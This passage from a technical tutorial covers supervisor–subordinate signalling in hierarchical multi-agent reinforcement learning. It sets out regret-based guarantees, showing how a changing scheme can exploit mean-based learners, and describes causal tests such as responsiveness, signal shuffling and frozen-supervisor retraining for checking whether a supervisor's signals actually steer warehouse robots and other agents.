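where C depends on the rewards and on how likely each state is. With a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, δ is 0.01 and the shortfall is at most 0.1 times C. To choose its scheme, the supervisor needs to know the regret bound but not the subordinate's algorithm.

The square root comes from the margin Δ that the supervisor has to leave, which is the amount the subordinate loses each time it disobeys. This margin lowers the supervisor's reward by an amount roughly proportional to Δ, because the supervisor has to give up recommendations that are only just worth following. But a subordinate that loses δ per round on average can disobey in at most a fraction δ/Δ of rounds. Ignoring constants, the supervisor's total loss is Δ + δ/Δ, which is lowest at Δ = √δ, where it equals 2√δ.

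For the recommendation letters, Lin and Chen's proof shows that the professor can secure exactly 2/3 − 2√(2δ/3) + δ. The table applies this formula, and its last column gives the most the professor could earn if δ were the employer's average swap regret.

| Average regret δ | Weak candidates to recommend | Payoff the professor can secure | Highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
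| 0.01 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 46% | 0.62 | 0.668 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At δ = 0.01, the professor gives up about 0.15 of its 0.667 to protect itself against the employer's mistakes. If the professor kept recommending half of the weak candidates, the employer would lose nothing by ignoring every letter, so the professor would have no guarantee of any hires.

Lin and Chen's general formula gives a much weaker guarantee than this exact calculation. In the letters example, its constant C is about 10.6, so at δ = 0.01 the formula allows a shortfall of 1.06, which is more than the professor's whole payoff. The shortfall also shrinks slowly as the subordinate learns, since halving it takes 16 times as many rounds if regret grows as √T.

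The professor doesn't have to announce its scheme here, because the employer responds to what past letters turned out to mean. A professor that never changes its scheme therefore earns nearly what it would by formal commitment. Changing the scheme over time can't remove the square root in general. For any supervisor strategy, Lin and Chen construct a learner that stays within the regret bound and limits the supervisor to what it could secure if the regret were half as large.

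### How a changing scheme can earn more than U*

Many no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning that after a given signal they rarely take an action whose total past reward after that signal is clearly below another action's. In exponential weights, for example, an action's probability grows exponentially with this total. When a signal's meaning changes, the totals adjust slowly, and a supervisor can exploit the delay.

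Lin and Chen prove this with an example that has two equally likely states and three actions. The table lists the supervisor's payoff first and uses 0.01 for a small constant in the example.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The supervisor wants the subordinate to take R in state B. But if B is more likely than A, the subordinate prefers M, and if B is no more likely than A, the supervisor's average reward from R is zero or negative. U* is therefore 0.

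Now the game runs for 10,000 rounds, and the subordinate always takes the action with the highest total so far for the current signal. For the first 5,000 rounds, the supervisor sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. After 2,500 rounds with signal 1, the subordinate's totals for that signal are 25 for L, −2,500 for M and 0 for R.

In the second half, the supervisor sends signal 1 in state B and a new signal 3 in state A. Each time signal 1 appears, the total for L falls by 1 and the total for M rises by 1. After 25 such rounds R takes the lead, and M takes another 2,475 rounds to catch up. The supervisor earns 2 in each of those rounds and about 0 in all others, for an average of 0.495 per round. Lin and Chen's version has only two signals and reuses signal 2 for state A in the second half. With the payoffs they print, the supervisor would lose 2 points in each of those rounds,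 which would cancel the gain. Adding the third signal avoids this loss.

The subordinate's regret for signal 1 is zero, because neither always taking M nor always taking R would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game, and always taking L would have earned it far less. Its swap regret is 2,475, because it would have earned 1 more by taking M in every round in which it took R. Low regret still protected the subordinate from doing worse than it would have without signals. It earned about 0.25 per round, mostly from signal 2, while the best single action would have earned it about 0.

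### The cap against a no-swap-regret learner

If the subordinate is a no-swap-regret learner, the supervisor's average payoff is at most

U* + C′·SReg(T)/T

This holds even if the supervisor knows the learner's algorithm and sees its current policy before every round. With a swap regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most 0.01 times C′.

Lin and Chen prove this by treating each signal and the action that followed it as one combined signal. Averaged over time, even a changing scheme is then equivalent to a single fixed scheme with more signals. Low swap regret means that the subordinate's action was nearly the best one for each combined signal. The supervisor therefore earns no more than it could with a fixed scheme and a subordinate that responds nearly optimally, and having more signals than actions doesn't raise U*.

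The possible excess is smaller than the possible shortfall because the subordinate loses more from one kind of mistake than from the other. At the professor's optimum, the employer loses a full point for each additional weak candidate it hires, so an employer that loses 0.01 on average makes at most 0.01 extra hires. It loses almost nothing by ignoring a letter that is only just worth following, so it can ignore many such letters for the same loss.

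The constant C′ still matters. In an example from Hartline, the leader earns 1 only if it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and earns 0 in every other case. The follower prefers Right by a small amount ε when the leader plays Up and is indifferent otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a follower with average regret r can let the leader earn r/ε per round. If ε is 0.01, an average regret of 0.01 is enough for the leader to earn 1 per round.

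With only two actions, low regret for each signal is enough to keep swap regret low. Replacing every aisle trip after σ = 1 with the corridor means always taking the corridor after σ = 1, so swap regret can't exceed twice the regret bound. Suppose the warehouse supervisor signals honestly for 1,000 trips and then sends σ = 1 on every trip. The robot learns after each trip how long each route would have taken, and after each signal it picks the route with the lower total time so far.

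In the first 1,000 trips, the corridor builds up a lead of 250 × 20 = 5,000 seconds after σ = 1. Each later trip reduces this lead by 2.5 seconds on average, so the lead lasts for another 2,000 trips. The robot therefore takes the corridor on 2,250 of the 3,000 trips, or three quarters, which is the same share that the best fixed scheme could achieve.

### Which side to hold fixed

If predictable behaviour matters most, the builder should freeze the supervisor's scheme and leave a margin that matches the subordinate's regret. If the supervisor keeps training, the lower guarantee no longer holds, because a no-regret learner may not play close to a best response when the scheme keeps changing. In TAG both levels keep learning, so the lower guarantee wouldn't apply even if the workers were no-regret learners.

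If the subordinate should resist exploitation, the builder has to choose its learning algorithm accordingly. Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, and Hartline explains the construction. The subordinate runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its actions. It mixes their recommendations so that the probability of consulting each copy equals the probability of taking the matching action, and it scales the feedback to each copy by that same probability. In the three-action game, the copy for R would have received almost no feedback before the subordinate switched to R, so it would soon find that M earns more, long before the old totals showed it.

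With nine actions and five signals, this takes 45 copies. That is easy with tables of numbers but awkward with neural networks.

### Several learners at once

If there are several subordinates and each one's average swap regret goes to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. These are the equilibria that private signals can produce in a game like Chicken. If only their average ordinary regret goes to zero, the frequencies are guaranteed only to approach a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

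Even if play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, it may not approach the one the supervisor prefers. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, the robots' average reward in a correlated equilibrium ranges from 3.6 to 5.25, and at the low end they collide in one encounter out of five. The supervisor also can't rule out that one robot always goes and the other always yields, because neither robot would have swap regret.

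The frequencies may also settle while the agents keep changing their actions. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, two players always respond to each other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, and only the average over the whole cycle is a correlated equilibrium. A result about frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee that the subordinate will take the right action at the particular moment a supervisor needs it.

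### From the theorems to deep hierarchies

Lin and Chen assume independent rounds and a single subordinate with a known regret bound and no private information. Deep multi-agent learning usually violates all of these assumptions.

A TAG worker's actions affect its next state. The regret formulas hold the sequence of states fixed and change only the actions, so they don't measure the reward a different policy would have received here. Lin and Chen report that Jain and Perchet reached similar but less precise conclusions in 2024 for a learning receiver and a state that changes over time. Most other work on changing states assumes that receivers calculate their best response.

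A signal about a lasting condition also changes what the subordinate expects next. Suppose a pallet stays until the next trip with probability 0.8. After an honest σ = 1, the robot starts that trip expecting a pallet with probability 0.8 instead of 0.25, and it takes the corridor without another signal. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) treats the receiver's belief as the state of a planning problem, so each signal changes the belief the receiver brings to the next round.

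*Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) also lets the receivers' actions change the state. Each receiver acts once and sees the history only after a delay. The sender's best payoff rises with the delay, and once the delay is long enough, a simple scheme that ignores history comes close to the best payoff possible without any history. This is encouraging for builders who want simple supervisors, but it assumes the receivers know how the state evolves and which scheme the sender uses.

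The cap on the supervisor's payoff can fail even against a no-swap-regret learner if the subordinate has private information. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a stricter measure for games with private information or several moves, called "profile swap regret". A learner resists manipulation in these games exactly when its average profile swap regret goes to zero. They also found that, unlike in simple one-round games, the outcomes such learning can produce differ from those a mediator can bring about.

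The builder can avoid the problem by giving the supervisor everything the subordinate observes, as Lin and colleagues do in their Markov signalling game. Each observation then becomes part of the context, and the subordinate needs low regret for every combination of observation and signal. This works when there are only a few possible observations, but it gives no useful bound for camera images, which rarely repeat exactly.

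The missing regret bound may be the hardest gap to close. The bounds above are for algorithms that explore enough and keep separate records for each signal. PPO with a neural network has no comparable guarantee, and it may stop exploring. A robot that has stopped exploring and always obeys a false σ = 1 adds 2.5 seconds of regret on every trip, so its average regret never goes to zero. PPO discards old data, but its network's weights retain the effects of earlier updates, so it may still be vulnerable to the exploitation that works on mean-based learners.

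Lin and Chen's supervisor also knows the rewards and how likely each state is. In several papers, the supervisor lacks some of this knowledge, but the subordinate is usually simpler.

- Bernasconi and colleagues, whose sender can't make every recommendation worth following while it learns the probabilities, limit the receiver's total loss from obeying instead. If the sender sees only the events that occur along the way, it can keep its own regret to order √T while the receiver's is of order T^(3/4), or keep both to order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, that means about 100 and 1,000, or about 460 each. The receiver simply obeys throughout.
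- *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) covers repeated and Markov tasks with unknown probabilities, but its receivers choose the best immediate action given correct beliefs.
- *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) has a sender that discovers how strongly a receiver misjudges the evidence. The bias never changes, so the receiver doesn't learn.
- *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) shows that a sender can learn to persuade a receiver with an unknown private signal if the receiver has only two actions. The receiver updates its beliefs correctly and again isn't a learner.

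Two papers keep the learning agent but change the supervisor's task. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) replaces U* with a more modest target, a strategy that small changes would not improve much. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the supervisor steers several no-regret learners without knowing their rewards, but it does so by paying them, which changes those rewards. The paper also cites a proof that without payments, the supervisor can't in general learn an agent's rewards unless it knows details of the agent's algorithm.

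A builder without a theoretical regret bound can still estimate regret from logs. In the warehouse, the camera records whether the aisle was clear, so the builder can calculate how long each route would have taken on every past trip. When the log doesn't show what reward the other actions would have brought, Hartline describes a standard correction that divides each observed reward by the probability that the subordinate chose that action and counts zero for the others. The resulting estimate is correct on average if the subordinate tries every action often enough and the log includes those probabilities. For a task with many steps, the builder would have to apply the correction to whole sequences of actions, and the estimates quickly become noisy. A low estimate applies only to the scheme that was running at the time, so the builder has to measure again if the supervisor changes its scheme.

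## Testing whether the steering works

A hierarchy can earn high rewards while its subordinates ignore every signal from the supervisor, because they may have learned to do the task by themselves. A builder has to test the signals separately from the reward to find out whether the supervisor steers the subordinates.

### What TAG's plots show

Paolo and colleagues examined the signals in two of their two-level systems on Simple Spread, 2PPO and MAPPO-PPO (a MAPPO supervisor above four PPO workers). For each episode, they found the signal the supervisor sent a worker most often when that worker made a particular move, and they plotted the results over the course of training. The most frequent signal for each move stayed the same over many episodes when they compared a worker's moves with its own signals, but changed every episode when they used a different worker's signals. They conclude that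 the stable pairings reflect real information flow through the hierarchy.

The comparison with another worker rules out some explanations, such as the supervisor sending one signal almost all the time. In that case, the same signal would have been the most frequent one for every move of every worker, and both sets of plots would have been stable.

But the supervisor in these systems sees everything its workers see, so supervisor and worker may both be reacting to the same state. Suppose worker A moves left whenever its landmark is on the left, and the supervisor sends A signal 3 in the same situation. A's left moves will then coincide with signal 3 even if A ignores the signal. Worker B stands somewhere else and moves for other reasons, so B's moves don't match A's signals. The plots would look just like the published ones, even though no signal had any effect.

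The difference between the two sets of plots is still some evidence of influence. A supervisor is unlikely to learn to match its signals to a particular worker if that worker has never responded to them. But the worker may have responded early in training and later learned to manage without the signals, while the supervisor kept sending them.

Finding the most frequent signal also reveals little about how strong the association is. With five possible signals, one that accompanies only 21 percent of left moves can be the most frequent. Anyone who repeats the analysis should also check the signals in the code, because the paper describes MAPPO-PPO's supervisor as sending continuous numbers but analyses its output as five discrete signals.

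### Two robots with similar records

A log of signals and moves isn't enough to test whether the steering works, as two versions of the warehouse robot show. At the junction, each robot turns left into the corridor or right into the aisle. There is a pallet on one trip in four, and the supervisor sends σ = 1 exactly when it sees one. The first robot has its own camera, turns left whenever it sees a pallet, and ignores σ. The second has no camera and turns left with probability 0.9 when σ = 1 and 0.2 when σ = 0.

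| | Robot with a camera | Robot without a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent signal on left turns | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent signal on right turns | 0 | 0 |
| Trips on which signal and turn agree | 100% | 82.5% |
| Change in the chance of a left turn when only σ changes | 0 | 0.7 |

Plots like TAG's would usually look the same for both robots. Worse, the turn matches the signal more often for the robot that ignores the signal.

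*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes seeing from doing. Watching a system run gives the observational distribution, while setting a variable regardless of what would normally determine it gives the interventional distribution. Measuring influence requires the interventional distribution, so the builder has to set σ.

Responsiveness does this for a single observation o and two signals σ and σ′:

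D_TV( π(·|o,σ), π(·|o,σ′) ) = ½ Σ_a | π(a|o,σ) − π(a|o,σ′) |

For the robot without a camera, this is ½ (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. For the robot with a camera, it is 0, because its action probabilities depend only on the picture.

A builder can average this quantity over observations and pairs of signals, but should also keep the largest values. If a robot reacts strongly to one signal out of five and treats the other four alike, six of the ten possible pairs have a responsiveness of 0, so the average understates the strong reaction.

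### Informative messages that change nothing

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are related to what it observes or does, and another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behaviour. Most measures in the papers it reviewed detected only positive signalling.

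Lowe and colleagues had two agents play a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new random payoff matrix, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action. To test whether this helped the other agent, the researchers trained a second set of agents and replaced their messages with random ones before delivery. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own action for three sizes of payoff matrix.

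| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages were about as informative when no agent received them, and the agents earned about the same reward. This happened because each agent used the same hidden layers for its messages and its actions. These layers learned to separate situations that called for different actions, so the messages reflected the chosen action as a by-product. With separate networks, most of the relationship between messages and actions disappeared.

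TAG's supervisors and workers have separate networks, so this particular by-product can't explain the plots. The experiment does show that informative messages need not have a purpose. Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages directly and recomputed the other agent's action probabilities. In 89.3 percent of the 2×2 games, and in over 97 percent of the larger ones, the influence score was within 2 percent of its minimum. (The reported minimum isn't zero but the logarithm of the number of possible messages, such as 1.386 for four, so a builder who reuses the measure should look at the excess above that.)

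TAG's analysis is closest to a measure called instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. Lowe and colleagues list this measure as sufficient evidence of positive listening. But when both agents can see the same state, the measure can be high even if the second agent ignores the messages, as the example of the robot with a camera shows. The measure can also miss real influence. If a message means "go left" in half of all situations and "go right" in the other half, a perfectly obedient subordinate can show no overall association between messages and moves.

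### Influence at the moments that matter

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the influence of a message as it happens. They compare the receiver's action probabilities after the actual message with the average over the messages it might have received. In the notation used here, this is

D_KL( π(·|o,σ) ‖ Σ_σ′ p(σ′|o) π(·|o,σ′) )

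where p(σ′|o) is the probability of signal σ′ given what the receiver observes. For the robot without a camera, the average chance of a left turn is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. With natural logarithms, the influence is about 0.60 when σ = 1 and 0.07 when σ = 0, for an average of 0.2. The rare signal has the larger effect because it moves the robot further from its usual behaviour.

If a tester weights each signal by its probability given what the *supervisor* sees, a supervisor that always sends σ = 1 for a pallet gets a score of zero, even if the robot obeys every signal. Responsiveness avoids this problem because it compares the signals directly, including those the supervisor would not have sent.

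Jaques and colleagues found that in their two games, in which agents share a limited supply of apples, an agent's influence rose above its own average on fewer than 10 percent of steps. A low average therefore doesn't prove that the steering fails. The warehouse supervisor needs to influence the robot at the junction, and including measurements from an empty corridor would only lower the average.

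They also rewarded agents for sending influential messages and argued that such messages must be useful, because the receivers learned only from their own rewards and could ignore anything unhelpful. The evidence partly supports this. Across 100 experimental conditions, agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But the employer in the recommendation-letter game responds to every letter and gains nothing on average, so a subordinate can respond to messages without benefiting from them.

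### Replace the signals

A builder can first run the finished system on new episodes, both with the normal signals and with several replacements for them. Suppose the robot without a camera has learned to follow σ exactly.

| Signals during the test | Average trip |
|---|---|
| Normal | 12.5 seconds |
| Always 0 | 17.5 seconds |
| Always 1 | 20 seconds |
| Shuffled between trips | 18.1 seconds |
| Random, with 0 and 1 equally likely | 18.8 seconds |

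If none of the replacements makes a difference, that is evidence against the steering, at least on this task. Finding a difference is weaker evidence for it. A robot that had learned without any signal would take 17.5 seconds, so the signal saves 5 seconds per trip, but most of the replacements suggest a larger benefit because they also include the harm that false signals do to a robot that relies on them.

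Networks can also fail simply because an input is unfamiliar, which Lowe and colleagues warn can happen when messages are set to zero. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), which evolved controllers for pairs of small robots, describes a similar problem. If one robot signals almost constantly, its partner may come to rely on that input, and cutting it off can disrupt the partner for reasons other than the loss of information. The study therefore added a condition in which signals still arrived but from random directions, so the receiver could tell that the sender had signalled but not where it was.

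Shuffling works on the same principle. It uses real signals from other trips, which keeps their frequencies the same but removes their connection to the current state. When the supervisor holds signals for several steps, the builder should shuffle whole sequences to preserve their timing.

With several subordinates, the test's result can depend on whether the builder shuffles their signals together or separately. In the game of Chicken, the best private recommendations earn each robot 5.25 on average. The state never changes, so replacing both robots' recommendations with those from another encounter leaves the average unchanged. If the builder shuffles each robot's recommendations separately, the average falls to 5.06, and the robots collide in one encounter out of 16. Shuffling the signals together would therefore not reveal the supervisor's contribution, which consists entirely of coordinating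 the two robots.

Detecting small effects requires many test episodes. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), setting all messages to zero lowered the success rate from 89.4 to 88.6 percent when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89 to 30.26 percent when they could see only part of it. The paper presents these drops as confirmation that the agents actively used the messages. To detect the 0.8-point drop reliably, a builder would need about 24,000 independent episodes per condition. Running both conditions on the same episodes can reduce this number because it removes the variation between easy and hard starts.

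The test episodes should also be new. The robot study selected its controllers on one set of episodes and tested them on 100 others, because a controller that scores best in a handful of episodes probably did so partly by luck. The builder also needs to train the system several times, because even a thousand episodes from one trained system can't show how much results vary between training runs.

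### Switch one signal and hold everything else fixed

To measure responsiveness in a real system, the builder saves a set of observations and runs the subordinate's policy on each one with every possible signal. If the subordinate has memory, the builder also has to hold its internal state fixed. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the current signal with the effects of earlier ones, as Jaques and colleagues point out.

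A trained network reacts slightly to almost any input, so a nonzero response to σ doesn't show that the steering works. The builder can add a dummy input to the policy before training, fill it with random values, and measure how strongly the trained policy responds to it. If the response to σ is no larger than this at any important decision, that is evidence that the steering isn't working. Lowe and colleagues describe a simpler check for one extreme case. If every weight from the signal into the network's first layer is zero, the subordinate can't be responding to the signal. Nonzero weights don't show that it is responding, though, because in their experiments the unused messages had weights about as large as those of the useful inputs.

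Some effects appear only later. A signal might leave the robot's next move unchanged but alter its memory and make it turn at the following junction. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) tests for delayed effects by running agents for 50 steps under one condition, switching an input between "safe" and "unsafe", and recording the next 50 steps. It also disables one communication channel at a time. In bridged-3PPO, where workers receive signals from two levels, the builder could do the same to find out which level's signals they use.

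*MAGIC* (2026) compares two predicted futures that differ only in one agent's action and measures how far its teammates' later states diverge. A supervisor's signal is its action, so the same method can measure how the signal affects subordinates. The method relies on a learned model of the environment, whose errors can be mistaken for influence. A builder with a simulator can instead restart it from a saved state and run it once with each of two signals, using the same random numbers both times.

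The builder can also measure how steering affects the outcome the system is meant to produce. Liu and Wang (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, intervene on a single agent and choose the intervention with the largest causal effect on an outcome that combines the main task with an additional aim. By that standard, a signal that changes every turn but leaves delivery times the same has no useful effect.

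### Compare with a flat system

Even a signal that the subordinates clearly use may be unnecessary, because they might have learned to do equally well without it. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training the system from scratch both with and without communication. If the version without signals does as well, this is evidence that the supervisor's signals are unnecessary, whatever the other tests found.

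For a fair comparison, the two versions need the same size and training budget. When Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues found that independent learners finished ahead of the hierarchical 3PPO on Balance, the flat system had four learners and the hierarchy had seven. If the hierarchy had won, its extra networks might have been the reason. Equal numbers of episodes don't guarantee equal computation either. Gupta and colleagues report that training took 12 hours without the central agent and 14 with it on their navigation task, and 14 and 18 hours respectively on the walking task.

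The closest control for a steered hierarchy is the same hierarchy trained from the start with a constant signal. Its subordinates have the same networks as the steered ones and can adapt to the lack of information. The builder should also tune an ordinary flat system for comparison, since the constant-signal version may contain networks that do nothing.

A tie is stronger evidence on a task where subordinates need information from others. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), at least two agents had to work together to catch each prey. Communication wasn't critical with a penalty of 0.50, but the agents couldn't solve the task without it when the penalty was 0.75. Hiding something from the subordinates can also make signals necessary. When Gupta and colleagues prevented just one of three agents from seeing the others, all three versions of their central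 agent did better than learners without messages.

### Retrain the subordinates while the supervisor stays frozen

If a supervisor sends σ = 1 on every trip and the robot still obeys it, the robot will respond strongly when the builder switches the signal, so the steering seems to work. The builder can test whether it would last by freezing the supervisor and training the robot further, with enough exploration. If the robot stops responding to the signal while its own reward rises, the steering depended on the robot not having learned enough yet.

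The builder should also train new subordinates from random starting weights under the same frozen supervisor. If they learn to use the signals and perform as well as the original team, the signals have a meaning that other subordinates can learn. If they repeatedly learn to ignore the signals, the original team may have succeeded only because its subordinates happened to respond while the signals were still changing. That would be a serious problem for a builder who expects to replace robots.

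### Swap in unfamiliar subordinates

A harder test pairs the supervisor with subordinates that learned under a different supervisor and gives them no time to adapt. In the two-state signalling game, teams from different training runs may use opposite codes. A supervisor paired with a subordinate from another run then succeeds every time if their codes match and never if they don't. If both codes are equally common, the average success rate over many pairs is one half, the same as without signals. Failing this test counts against any claim that the supervisor can steer subordinates in general, though it may still have steered the ones it trained with.

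*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) compares the original pair of agents with mismatched pairs and with a silent channel, using 10,000 new episodes and frozen networks. If the original pair does much better with messages than with silence, but mismatched pairs hardly improve, the messages carry information that only the original partners can use.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) found that pairs of agents could earn the maximum reward without interpreting their signals in the same way. When a third agent joined, these populations couldn't return to the best behaviour, even with more training. A high score within the original team therefore doesn't predict how quickly a newcomer will learn, and the builder has to measure that directly.

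The same test can detect changes in what the supervisor's signals mean. If the current supervisor works well with the current subordinate but badly with an earlier copy of it, the meanings have changed. TAG's plots also show pairings that change during training, but not whether the supervisor changed its signals or the subordinate changed its response.

### Test rare states deliberately

Ordinary test episodes contain few of the situations in which a mistake matters most. If a person stands in the aisle on one trip in 1,000, then 10,000 ordinary trips include about ten such cases. Even if the robot stays out every time, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its chance of entering is 26 percent. With 3,000 trips staged with a person in the aisle and no violations, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. The limit is still above zero, and for an action that must never happen, a single violation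 is enough to reject steering as the only safeguard.

The staged trips should include states that the system rarely reaches by itself, as well as missed and false signals, since the supervisor's camera can fail. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, extracted rules from the recorded behaviour of independently trained policies. The rule sets overlapped considerably, but on fresh states the policies chose the same action only 51.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. Similar records were thus almost useless for predicting whether the policies would act alike elsewhere. Likewise, a robot that follows signals on familiar trips may not follow them when a person appears.

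### Common failures and what to try

Over-reliance needs a separate check, because a strongly responsive subordinate can pass most of these tests and still be unable to function when the connection to its supervisor fails. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods that use communication need messages after training as well as during it. Gupta and colleagues mention earlier work that dropped messages at random during training to help agents cope with limited communication. In a hierarchy, the subordinate's policy also needs an input that marks when the signal is missing, or it may treat a missing signal as σ = 0.

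| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored signals | Responsiveness is no higher than for a dummy input, and replacing the signals doesn't change the reward. | Check that the task requires the supervisor's information. Start with a hand-written scheme, or temporarily reward informative signals. |
| Drifting meanings | The current team does well, but the supervisor fails with an earlier copy of the subordinate. | Make smaller supervisor updates, or freeze the supervisor once its signals are useful. |
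| Over-reliance on the supervisor | Without signals, the team does much worse than a flat system that never had any. | Drop signals at random in training and mark them as missing. |
| High influence with poor outcomes | Switching signals changes many actions, but the reward is no better than in a flat system, or the subordinate's own reward falls. | Check the supervisor's reward, remove any bonus for influence, and retrain the subordinate under a frozen scheme. |
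| Good average reward with rare violations | Ordinary episodes look safe, but staged ones contain forbidden actions. | Block those actions with a shield, and test the shield with faulty sensor data. |
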